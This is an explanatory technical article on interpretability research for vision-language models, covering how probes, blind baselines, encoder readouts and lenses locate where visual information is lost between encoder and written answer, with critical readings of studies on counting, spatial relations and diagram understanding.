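# Interpretability of multi-modal models as a guide to building stronger ones: probing, explaining answers and attributing abilities to components

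## What a vision-language model consists of and why its builders look inside

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Such models caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about what a picture contains. Most join two networks that started out separate: a vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model, which predicts text one word or word-piece at a time. A much smaller network, the connector, converts the encoder's output into input for the language model.

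Interpretability research on these models examines their internal vectors and their training to explain their answers. The motive is partly practical, since a developer who knows which part of a model causes an error can repair that part and leave the rest alone. Several research groups now present their findings as a guide to such repairs.

### From pixels to words

A vision-language model might receive a photograph of apples on a table and the question "How many apples are there?" The encoder divides the photograph into small square patches. In the models that *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes, the encoder works on tiles of 384 × 384 pixels, with patches 14 pixels wide. It returns 729 vectors per tile, one for each patch in a 27 × 27 grid, and each vector holds 1,152 numbers. To save computation, the model then joins the vectors in threes, which leaves 243 longer ones, and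 a two-layer connector maps these into the language model's input space. The model uses up to twelve tiles plus a thumbnail for a large picture, so one image can fill 13 × 243 = 3,159 positions in the input.

The vectors that come out of the connector are the visual tokens. The question takes another route: a tokenizer splits it into words and word-pieces, and a lookup table supplies a vector, called an embedding, for each. Since both kinds of vector have the same length, they can stand in one sequence. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, a study of what visual tokens encode, write that sequence in essentially this form:

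$$S = \big(\mathrm{proj}(v_1), \dots, \mathrm{proj}(v_m),\; e_1, \dots, e_n\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the encoder's $i$-th vector, proj is the connector, $m$ is the number of visual tokens, and the $e$'s are the embeddings of the $n$ text tokens. The language model has no special components for processing images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the patch vectors enter the context alongside the word embeddings.

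The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a weight for itself and every earlier position, then adds the weighted mixture of their vectors to its own. Because the image comes first, the words of the question can draw on all the visual tokens. In the usual one-directional arrangement, the visual tokens cannot draw on the question, so they have to carry whatever information any question might require. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model emits a word, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

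Training adjusts the weights so that the right words score highly. Take an image $I$, an instruction $q$ and a caption of $N$ tokens, $c_1$ to $c_N$. The loss that Krojer and colleagues use, the quantity that training drives down, then amounts to

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(c_j \mid I, q, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

The loss is summed over the caption's tokens alone, with the image and the instruction serving as context. *GroundAnything* (2026), a report on a model that locates objects in images, likewise computes the loss on the model's responses and excludes the visual inputs and prompts. Because this loss doesn't score the visual tokens directly, training improves them only as far as they help predict the next word. Where the preceding words already make that word easy to predict, training does little to make the model use the image.

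### Which parts learn, and when

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) summarises the common curriculum in four steps. First, developers pre-train a vision encoder or, more often, reuse an existing one. Many existing encoders come from CLIP and its successors, which learn to match images with their captions. Second, developers align the connector with a pre-trained language model, usually keeping the encoder and language model frozen (their weights do not change). Third, they apply supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, normally with every part unfrozen. Fourth, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward steers the updates. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which developers first train only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, and then train all three parts together.

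Many teams use a different training procedure. *StepX-Edge* (2026), which describes a model for on-device user interfaces, trains the language model from the first stage and keeps the main body of the encoder frozen to protect its general visual knowledge from noise early in training. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) includes a stage that trains the encoder and connector while the language model stays frozen. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen throughout because its purpose is to compare encoders. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) compares language models instead, and trains the connector on about 5 million samples, then the whole model on about 12 million. Some developers include images in the language model's own pre-training, and a few use no separate encoder.

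Knowing which parts were frozen helps in tracing a fault, because a frozen part cannot have learned anything during that stage of training. An ability that appears during the stage was either already present but unused in the frozen part or arose elsewhere. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, for 12,000 steps of eight examples each. An automated judge gave the resulting models' captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained Qwen2-VL-7B. A language model that has never had an image as input can evidently make considerable use of visual tokens once a small network has mapped them into its input space.

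### One wrong count, several suspects

Suppose the photograph shows eight apples and the model answers "six". The encoder may have merged neighbouring apples, or the connector may have discarded the detail that separates them. The language model may have received enough information but failed to turn it into the right numeral. The training captions may seldom have stated exact numbers, or a differently worded question might have produced "eight".

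The remedies differ enormously in how much training they require. Rewording the question requires none, and retraining a connector can take as few as half a million image-caption pairs. A new encoder means repeating the alignment and most of the training that followed it, and the base training in *GroundAnything* alone used more than 700 billion tokens. A benchmark score doesn't help in choosing a remedy. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score is the same whether the correct count is absent from the model's internal vectors, present but poorly aligned with the answer, or lost when the model writes its answer.

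Published diagnoses of miscounting conflict. *CountVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting objects in video, attributes the errors to the encoder and its training data, because image-caption pairs give essentially no supervision for number and CLIP fails to match a picture with the phrase "a photo of N objects" even when N is small. If so, the fix is a different encoder or different training data.

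Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed Qwen3-VL-32B small Go boards with up to 20 black stones, plus white ones as distractors, and scaled each stone to the size of one visual token. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's frozen vectors, to detect a black stone at each position. Adding up the detections gives a "hidden number" $N_H$, which they compared with the true number $N_G$ and with the number the model wrote, $N_P$:

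$$\text{vision gap} = |N_H - N_G|, \qquad \text{language gap} = |N_H - N_P|$$

Suppose a board has 12 stones. If the probe's count is 12 and the model writes 9, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 3. In Qwen3-VL, the vision gap averaged less than 0.1, while the language gap grew quickly above four stones. The probe was 99.4% accurate at the encoder and stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model, but the model's written counts were almost never right once boards had 15 stones.

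The researchers do the adding, so the result shows that each stone is readable but not that the model ever forms a total. El-Shangiti and colleagues partly address this gap by probing for the number itself, from one to nine, at the final text token, just before the model answers. Across four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three of their four probe types recovered the number with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 80%.

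Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, also locate the error late in the model, in the step that maps the last layer's vectors to the vocabulary. Fine-tuning only the output layer raised accuracy on their synthetic images by up to 21%, with consistent gains on photographs. Without changing the model's weights, El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a detector on its internal vectors to predict when it was about to miscount, asked again only in those cases, and gained up to 15.6 percentage points.

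For clean images of separate objects, the evidence favours a fault late in the language model. CLIP's failure at matching captions is compatible with this, because that test compares a sentence with a single summary vector for the whole picture, while a vision-language model receives the patch vectors. The encoder may still be at fault in crowded photographs, where Pang and colleagues concede that occlusion and varied objects may add perception errors that don't occur with Go stones.

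### Present, used, learned

The dispute involves three questions that call for different evidence: whether the information is present in the model's vectors, whether the model uses it to produce the answer, and what in the training put it there or failed to. A second experiment by Pang and colleagues gives a small answer to each. They trained a miniature model, with two encoder layers and two language layers, to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images contained at most 49 stones. The model counted text perfectly up to 99, while its accuracy on images was 100% up to 49 stones and 0% from 50 onwards.

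A probe trained only on boards within the 49-stone limit recovered the correct number on boards with up to 120, so the model's internal states contained the count. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers took boards within the trained range and masked between one and five of the visual tokens that the probe had marked as black stones. The model's answer fell by exactly that number. Above 49, the information was still present but no longer determined the answer. The errors began exactly where the training pairs of images and numerals ended, and many of the wrong answers were "49".

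A model that uses a piece of information must represent it, but it can also represent information it doesn't use. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues, called "seeing but not believing", that models may register the relevant visual cue internally without using it in the decision. The question about training is even harder to answer, because examining a finished model isn't enough. We have to compare models whose training differed in a known way.

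### The blind baseline

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the picture is to ask the same questions without it, which requires no access to the model's interior. The resulting score is the blind baseline. *SAW-Bench* (2026) obtains it from a language-only model that receives the question, the instructions and the answer options, which shows what wording and general knowledge alone can achieve. Other studies remove the image from the vision-language model itself, which is a tighter control because only the image changes. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the responses with and without the image $x_i$ as $M(x_i, q_i)$ and $M(\varnothing, q_i)$, where $M$ is the model and $q_i$ is the question.

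Vision-language models can score high on benchmarks without seeing the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and found that frontier models kept 70–80% of their reported scores on the main benchmarks. This ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a ratio of one half. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 46.1% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five commercial and open models answered correctly with no image. Lucky guesses can raise this figure too, because some of the questions were yes/no, and five models guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer to such a question 97% of the time.

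How much a model's score drops without the image depends largely on how the questions are written. The open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40–69% of that benchmark's plainest questions with the image and 5–9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that, within one benchmark, removing the images lowered scores on some tasks by up to 60 points, while Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. A score can also stay the same because the model fails with or without the image, as on one task in that benchmark where all three models scored zero both ways.

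A blind baseline tests the whole path from image to answer, so it cannot show where along that path a fault lies. Other methods test smaller parts of the path.

| Method | What it measures | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a small classifier can read a given fact from frozen internal vectors | Present |
| Lens | Which words or phrases have vectors closest to an internal vector | Present |
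| Attention knockout | Whether the answer survives when one group of tokens cannot attend to another | Used |
| Causal patching | Whether the answer changes to match when vectors from another input replace the originals | Used |
| Input attribution | How much each image region or earlier word contributed to a generated word | Used |
| Tests of written reasoning | Whether the reasoning a model writes out matches what determined its answer | Used |
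| Component attribution | How an ability changes when researchers swap, remove, freeze or retrain a part | Used or learned, depending on the change |

### How the field divides itself

Surveys group this work differently. In *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024) group it by whether the explanation concerns the data, the model (from single tokens up to whole architectures), or training and inference. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) classify studies by model family, technique and application. They conclude that methods from language models carry over with moderate adjustment, but that applications such as model editing and reducing hallucinations lag behind those for text.

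*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that record associations from methods that intervene in the model or pose counterfactual inputs, which is the scheme closest to the difference between presence and use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations of any kind, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which match what the model actually computed. It also describes the explanation of image models built on language models as underexplored, but it covers literature only up to May 2025, before most of the counting work above.

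Nearly all the methods in the table need the model's internal vectors, its weights or both, but commercial interfaces normally return only text. Most studies therefore use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the results may not carry over to the strongest systems. Even among open models, the choice can be narrow. Pang and colleagues limited their large-scale test to Qwen3-VL because the other open models they tried could not count reliably below ten.

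## Probing: measuring what visual information each stage holds

The stone detector that Pang and colleagues used on Go boards is a typical probe. To build one, researchers run hundreds or thousands of labelled images through the model and save the vectors at one stage. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from those vectors. Its accuracy on new images measures how readable the information is at that stage. Researchers can repeat this at the encoder, the connector and each layer of the language model, and a drop in accuracy between two stages suggests where to look for a fault. They also use probes to compare encoders, or to track one model during reinforcement learning.

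### How a probe works

Most probes are linear. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, a study of how models read diagrams, define theirs in essentially this way:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(W h_{l,t} + b\big)_y$$

The vector $h_{l,t}$ comes from layer $l$ and position $t$. Each row of the matrix $W$ contains one label's weights for the numbers in the vector. To score a label, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds the label's constant from $b$. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the label with the highest score. Training usually adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i)$, the same kind of loss used to train language models to predict words, where $p(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the right label for example $i$.

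Because a linear probe can only weigh and add, it misses some information that is plainly there. Suppose one number in a vector is +1 when the left circle is red and −1 when it is blue, and a second number does the same for the right circle. No weighted sum of the two separates matching circles from mismatched ones, although the vector settles the matter completely. A nonlinear probe inserts a hidden layer,

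$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)_y$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. This probe can work out whether the circles match. But then the probe has made the comparison, and its success doesn't show that the model ever did. Researchers therefore tend to prefer small probes and fit larger ones as a check.

Researchers also have to choose which vectors to probe, since an image produces hundreds at every layer. Averaging them all into one vector takes little compute but blurs together the information from separate patches. Probing each position separately avoids this, but it misses information spread across several positions.

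### Controls

Even a linear probe can score well on its training images by overfitting. A two-way probe on an encoder vector of 1,152 numbers has 1,153 adjustable values. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) trained probes of about this size on some 130 examples at a time. With so few examples, some linear rule will fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so probes need to be judged by their accuracy on held-out images. Zhang trained the probes to tell blurred images from sharp ones and kept both versions of each image on the same side of the split between training and test. A nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.02, which suggests that the linear probe wasn't missing much.

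In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe a control in which they train a second probe on the same vectors, with the labels randomly shuffled across images. If the second probe also did well, the first probe's success would reflect the probe's own capacity to learn the task and would be weak evidence about what information the vectors hold.

Testing probes on combinations of values left out of training guards against a subtler kind of memorising. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the coordinates of points on an 8 × 8 grid. The training plots paired each horizontal value with only six of the eight vertical ones, and the remaining 16 locations were used for the test. A probe that reads the two coordinates separately would succeed on those locations,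 but one that had only learned what each training location looks like would fail.

Yoshida and colleagues found a shortcut in their pilot experiments. Their diagrams contain lettered nodes joined by arrows, and one probe had to report the colour of node A. On some patches it reached 100% accuracy by reporting whatever colour the patch contained, without establishing whether the node was A. The shortcut stopped working when they added an equal number of diagrams without node A, labelled "absent". They also trained the probe on random layouts and tested it on fixed layouts that were not in the training data.

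### Blind models with legible encoders

In 2024 many researchers suspected that the encoder was the source of models' visual errors. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, on seven tasks that people find trivial. These included saying whether two circles overlap, counting the points where two lines cross and naming the circled letter in a word. The four models averaged 58.07%, against 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. Most models did better when the shapes or letters were farther apart, so a natural explanation is that the encoder misses fine detail.

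Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used linear probes before and after the connector in two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. The probes solved the overlapping-circles and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the difficulty was in turning visual information into the right words. Their evidence was narrow because it covered only two of the seven tasks and did not include the four commercial models that had produced the main scores.

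### Four encoders, six tasks

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison much broader, using four encoders with different training. DINOv2 had learned from images without labels or text. A second encoder had learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, while CLIP and SigLIP had learned to match images with captions. Each encoder also formed part of a vision-language model built on the same language model, Vicuña. Fu and colleagues report that the training that joined the parts changed only the connector, so the encoder inside each model was identical to the standalone one, and damage to the encoder could not explain a lower score.

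All six tasks depend on the images and need no expert knowledge. Three are matching tasks, in which one image has a dot marked REF, a second has four dots marked A to D, and the correct answer is the dot that corresponds to REF. Low-level matching uses two images of the same scene under different lighting or from different viewpoints. Semantic correspondence pairs similar parts of different things, such as the left legs of two animals, and the affordance task pairs parts with the same function, such as handles. The other three tasks are to identify which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, and which of three or four images shows a different object from the rest.

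For five of the six tasks, Fu and colleagues trained no probe at all. They used what they call a direct readout, a fixed calculation on the encoder's vectors. In the matching tasks it picks the dot whose vector points in the direction most similar to that of the reference dot:

$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \frac{f_{\mathrm{REF}} \cdot f_k}{\lVert f_{\mathrm{REF}} \rVert\, \lVert f_k \rVert}$$

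Here $f_{\mathrm{REF}}$ and $f_k$ are the encoder's vectors at the dots. For the odd-one-out task, the readout picks the image whose summary vector is least similar, on average, to the others. For painting style, it arranges the patch vectors in a matrix $F$ and computes $FF^{T}$, which records which features tend to occur together, regardless of their position in the picture. It then picks the painting with the closest $FF^{T}$. Only the depth task required training, on indoor scenes with known distances.

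Fu and colleagues compared each readout with the vision-language model's written answer and with its answer to a blank image. The results for two of the encoders were as follows:

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2: readout | DINOv2: answer | DINOv2: blind | CLIP: readout | CLIP: answer | CLIP: blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 0.25 | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 | 0.532 | 0.181 | 0.245 |
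| Semantic correspondence | 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.298 |
| Object affordance | 0.25 | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.295 | 0.171 | 0.149 |
| Depth order | 0.50 | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.618 |
| Art style | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 | 0.761 | 0.538 | 0.439 |
| Odd one out | about 0.33 | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.503 | 0.328 | 0.307 |

The readout beat the written answer in all 24 combinations of encoder and task. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ran from about 15 percentage points on semantic correspondence to about 45 on low-level matching. The image often helped the model little. With DINOv2, the model did worse on low-level matching with the image than without it, and its choices among the answer letters followed much the same pattern either way.

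The ranking of encoders also changed. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it came first on none. Fu and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing encoders by the benchmark scores of the finished models, a practice that has favoured CLIP and its relatives. The warning is sound, but the new ranking is little evidence that any other encoder is better for building these models. On the odd-one-out task, the four models all scored between 0.311 and 0.328, close to guessing.

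### Locating the loss

To find where performance falls, Fu and colleagues then applied the same readouts after the connector and after each layer of the language model. They found that the information could mostly still be read. The main exceptions were at the last layer, where DINOv2's readout performance for affordance and art style fell sharply. With the ImageNet encoder, art style became easier to read in the later layers of the language model, yet the model's answers were right only 53% of the time.

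To test whether the models had misunderstood the questions, the researchers placed one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples, leaving the model unchanged. One vector improved accuracy slightly, and using more barely improved it further.

Finally, they fine-tuned one part at a time on 5,000 examples of each task. They gave the encoder, the connector and the language model the same number of trainable parameters, 16.7 million, so that the largest part would not have an advantage from its size. Tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks but little improvement on the odd-one-out task. After tuning, the language model's early layers attended more to the marked dots.

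Tuning the language model also reduced the models' bias toward particular answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this bias as the total variation distance between the distribution of letters the models chose and that of the correct letters, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. On semantic correspondence, the distance was 0.337 before tuning. Tuning the language model cut it to 0.078, while tuning the encoder or the connector raised it to about 0.39.

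### What the readout gets for free

Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to use visual information that is easy to reach. The size of the gap supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the readout and the model perform different tasks. For the readout in the matching tasks, the researchers find the marked dots themselves, fetch the vectors at those coordinates, compare them with a formula chosen for the purpose and convert the best match into a letter. The vision-language model receives both photographs stitched into one small image, and has to read the tiny labels, match each to its dot, work out from the prompt which comparison to make and answer with a letter. A failure at any of these steps lowers its score, even if it could compare the dots well.

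The scores below chance suggest that poor use of the image was not the only problem. On object affordance, all four models scored between 0.147 and 0.178, while random choice would give about 0.25. A strong preference for letters that are wrong more often would produce such a result. The total variation distance on this task was 0.521, so about half the answers would need a different letter to match the distribution of correct answers. SigLIP's readout also scored only 0.248 on this task, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

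The use of frozen parts also matters, because if the language model really did stay frozen, it never adapted to visual input and would be unusually poor at using visual tokens. Fu and colleagues partly address this with three widely used models whose parts were trained together, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL. In these models, too, readouts were more accurate than the models' answers. They also tested models that accept several images by giving them the odd-one-out pictures separately instead of stitched together. Qwen-VL then reached 0.430, clearly above guessing but still below all four encoder readouts in the main experiment.

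The fine-tuning comparison is also not entirely fair, despite equal parameter counts, because the connector in these models processes each visual token separately and so cannot learn to compare two dots. Still, the gains from tuning the language model are better evidence of overlooked information than the readouts are. The encoder and connector stayed fixed, so any improvement in matching dots had to come from information already reaching the language model. Part of the gain, however, came from correcting the preference for certain letters, which needs no visual information. The experiment shows that the language model can learn to use more of what it receives, but the table exaggerates how much it was overlooking.

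### Breeds, counts and spatial relations

Chandhok and colleagues made the comparison more even by giving the probes and the models the same list of possible answers. They averaged the vectors for each image at the encoder and at the connector and trained a linear probe on each. At the language model's output they trained another probe and also scored the written answer. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

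| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Counting from 1 to 4 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |

Accuracy barely fell across the stages for common objects, and it fell by about a dozen points for counting. For breeds and species, it dropped sharply between the connector and the output. A larger language model helped somewhat. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the accuracy of written answers about dog breeds rose from 31.0% at 7 billion parameters to 49.4% at 34 billion, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at about 90%.

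Chandhok and colleagues describe this knowledge as failing to reach the response, but the probe had a large advantage over the vision-language model. It trained on labelled photographs of the breeds in the test, so it learned which vectors go with the name "Airedale", a link the vision-language model had to know already. The probe shows that the encoder separates the breeds, but the model may never have learned to match their names to their appearance. The researchers give a similar explanation, noting that only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. They suggest adding more such examples and leaving the encoder unchanged.

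Chandhok and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for spatial relations. Probes at the encoder and the connector did poorly at telling whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, which they take as support for Tong and colleagues' (2024) argument that encoders need improving. Yet the models' written answers on this task were right more often than the probes. Unless the extra correct answers came from wording or a lucky bias, the language model must have obtained the positions from the visual tokens, so the probes missed information that was there. Averaging the patch vectors is a likely reason, because it discards their order and keeps only the information each vector contains about its own location. The result is therefore weak evidence that encoders lack spatial information.

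### Points on a scatter plot

Tartaglini and colleagues probed for position more carefully and recovered it at the encoder without error. Their test, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes. The questions ask a model to count the points, give a point's coordinates, estimate a distance, find a minimum or maximum, or compute a mean. The three models they examined closely always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16.

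The researchers trained sixteen probes at each layer, one for each combination of shape and colour. In all three models, the encoder probes predicted the coordinates with 100% accuracy on the held-out locations. Accuracy within the language models varied. In LLaVA-OneVision, it dropped sharply and didn't recover. In Llama 3.2, whose language layers access the visual vectors through separate attention layers, accuracy rose gradually but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout.

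The models' behaviour fits the probe results. When asked to list every point's coordinates, InternVL3 stayed near perfect even on crowded plots, while Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision fell to about 20%. Both improved substantially on the basic questions when the researchers wrote the true coordinates into the prompt, which suggests that they could do the arithmetic once they had the numbers. This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because changing the language model's input changed its answers. The researchers place the fault in how information passes from the encoder to the language model.

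Supplying the true coordinates consistently lowered accuracy on plots with 16 to 128 points, where the questions concerned correlations, clusters or outliers. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the three models' overall scores from 54–67% to 78–86%. Tartaglini and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fundamental limits in the architecture, but their detailed results make that doubtful. After fine-tuning, InternVL3 counted points with 100% accuracy and gave their positions with 99.2% accuracy. Among commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 95.4% on the basic tasks without any such training. GPT-5 gave every position correctly but got only 19.7% of the means right, so reading coordinates was not its main problem.

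### Arrows in a diagram

Yoshida and colleagues found a less clear case in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model named a node's colour correctly in 95.5% of their synthetic diagrams and an edge's colour in 80.6%. It scored 53.9% when asked which way an arrow pointed and 55.9% when asked whether a two-step path led from one node to another, where guessing gives 50%. They trained probes at every patch position in the encoder and the language model, and at every word of the question.

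Node attributes could be read from patches near the node in question, and more easily in deeper layers. Counts could be read from almost anywhere in the image, including blank background patches. In LLaVA-1.5, an earlier model, even a single node's attributes were easier to read from the background than from the node itself. For most properties, probe accuracy also jumped at the word in the question that named the node or edge. The language model seems to gather the relevant visual details once the text has identified the target.

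The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on arrow direction and two-step paths, which Yoshida and colleagues count as readable even though the model answers at close to chance. Their standard is lenient because a property counts as readable if a probe beats chance at any position, and each layer's score comes from its most accurate position. Luck alone will push the best of many positions above chance. A classifier that guessed between two directions on 200 test diagrams, at 100 independent positions, would average about 59% accuracy at its best position. The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring patches are not independent and the "absent" label gives the probe another way to be wrong. It could still matter, because properties of edges stayed near the chance threshold throughout the encoder and were also near chance in a second model, Qwen2.5-VL. Probing individual words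 avoids the problem of picking the best patch, but for two-step paths the results were only slightly above chance.

So the encoder may not make arrow direction easy to read. It may also spread the information over several patches, where a probe at one position would miss it. Tartaglini and colleagues saw this spreading when they swapped vectors between pairs of scatter plots. At the first encoder layer, swapping only the vectors for patches that contained points always changed the model's answer to match the other plot. In deeper layers this worked less often, because other patches also carried part of the information.

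### Blurring what the question asks about

Zhang approached the problem from the output side. He located the part of the image that a question concerned, blurred it, and measured how far the model's predictions for the next word moved. His index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

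Here $f$ gives the model's probabilities for the next word, $q$ is the question, $x$ the original image and $x_\sigma$ the blurred version. Across six models and three benchmarks, the index was below 0.05 on 40–97% of the samples. Models from different families also tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.37.

Zhang tested 83 samples on which blurring the image had barely affected Qwen3-VL-8B. Linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred images from sharp ones with 72–79% accuracy, but blurring changed the models' most likely next word on only 2–11% of the samples. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and attributes the gap of 66–71 percentage points to a failure to pass the signal from the encoder to the output.

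The subtraction makes the gap look larger than it is. A probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time, which would produce a gap of about 0.4. Zhang also selected the samples because Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed on them, so that model's low rate of 2.4% was nearly guaranteed. The rates of 6–11% in the other five models are more informative because the selection did not depend on those models.

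More importantly, the probe detects blurring, but the question was about something else. An encoder's vectors can reflect the blur and still represent the spoon in the blurred region, in which case the answer should stay the same. Many of the answers that didn't change were correct. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL's error rate on the least sensitive fifth of samples was 10.5%. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions, it made fewer mistakes on the least sensitive fifth than on the most sensitive. The experiment shows that the encoder's vectors often change without changing the answer, but it can't show whether the model ignored the evidence or still had enough of it.

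### Readable information need not be used

Tartaglini and colleagues point out that a probe may rely on features that the model ignores or uses for an unrelated computation. The language model therefore may not use the vectors the way the probe does.

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that probes find. Wherever a probe had beaten chance, they replaced the vector with an average over all their test diagrams and all positions, which carries no information about any particular diagram. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from overwriting the same number of randomly chosen positions. Late in the encoder, overwriting the positions where probes had succeeded lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on node shape by 55.7 points more than overwriting random ones, and on edge colour by 32.9 points more. The model clearly depends on those positions, but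 overwriting a vector erases everything it holds, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the particular pattern the probe learned to read.

For arrow direction, the difference never exceeded two points either way. The model was already answering at close to chance, so the damage could barely lower its accuracy. A model must answer well for this kind of damage to reveal what information it uses, but the claim that a model neglects what it has seen concerns the questions it gets wrong. Testing that claim requires an intervention that could correct a wrong answer, such as inserting vectors from a diagram whose arrow points the other way and checking whether the answer changes to match.

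## Translating visual tokens into words

A probe can find only the properties that researchers have labelled. For example, a probe trained on the colours of nodes cannot reveal that the same vector also encodes a shape. A lens can find properties that researchers did not choose in advance, because it compares a visual token with a large collection of vectors that already have descriptions and returns the descriptions of the closest ones. It needs no labelled images and usually no training.

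### Score, select, describe

Krojer and colleagues set out the procedure that the common lenses share. Let $h$ be a visual token's vector at some layer, and let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be reference vectors with descriptions $d_1, d_2, \dots$. The lens first computes a similarity score for every reference vector,

$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

then selects the few with the highest scores, typically five, and finally returns their descriptions. The lenses differ in the reference vectors and in the similarity function $f$:

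| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity | Description returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | The input embedding of each vocabulary entry | Cosine | A word or word-piece |
| LogitLens | The output matrix's vector for each vocabulary entry | Inner product | A word or word-piece |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words in sentences, saved at several layers | Cosine | A word and its sentence |

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. The inner product equals the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so under LogitLens a word with a long reference vector can outrank one whose direction fits better.

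LatentLens, introduced by Krojer and colleagues, differs from other methods mainly in comparing visual tokens with vectors that reflect a word's context. The word "stories" has the same input embedding whether it means tales or floors, but after a few layers of attention, its vector in "building with many stories" also reflects the building. Words after "stories" can't affect this vector, so they don't affect the match.

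### One patch through three lenses

The paper shows the top results of each lens for randomly chosen patches. One patch comes from layer 16 of a model that joins CLIP to OLMo-7B, an open language model. EmbeddingLens returns "him", "men" and "Boys" for it. LogitLens returns "minority", "mostly" and the fragment "oya". LatentLens returns three phrases, about a balding man near a cart, an older man on a bench and a group of diners. These phrases describe other photographs, so the patch need not contain a cart or a bench. The LatentLens phrases and the EmbeddingLens words all refer to people, mostly men.

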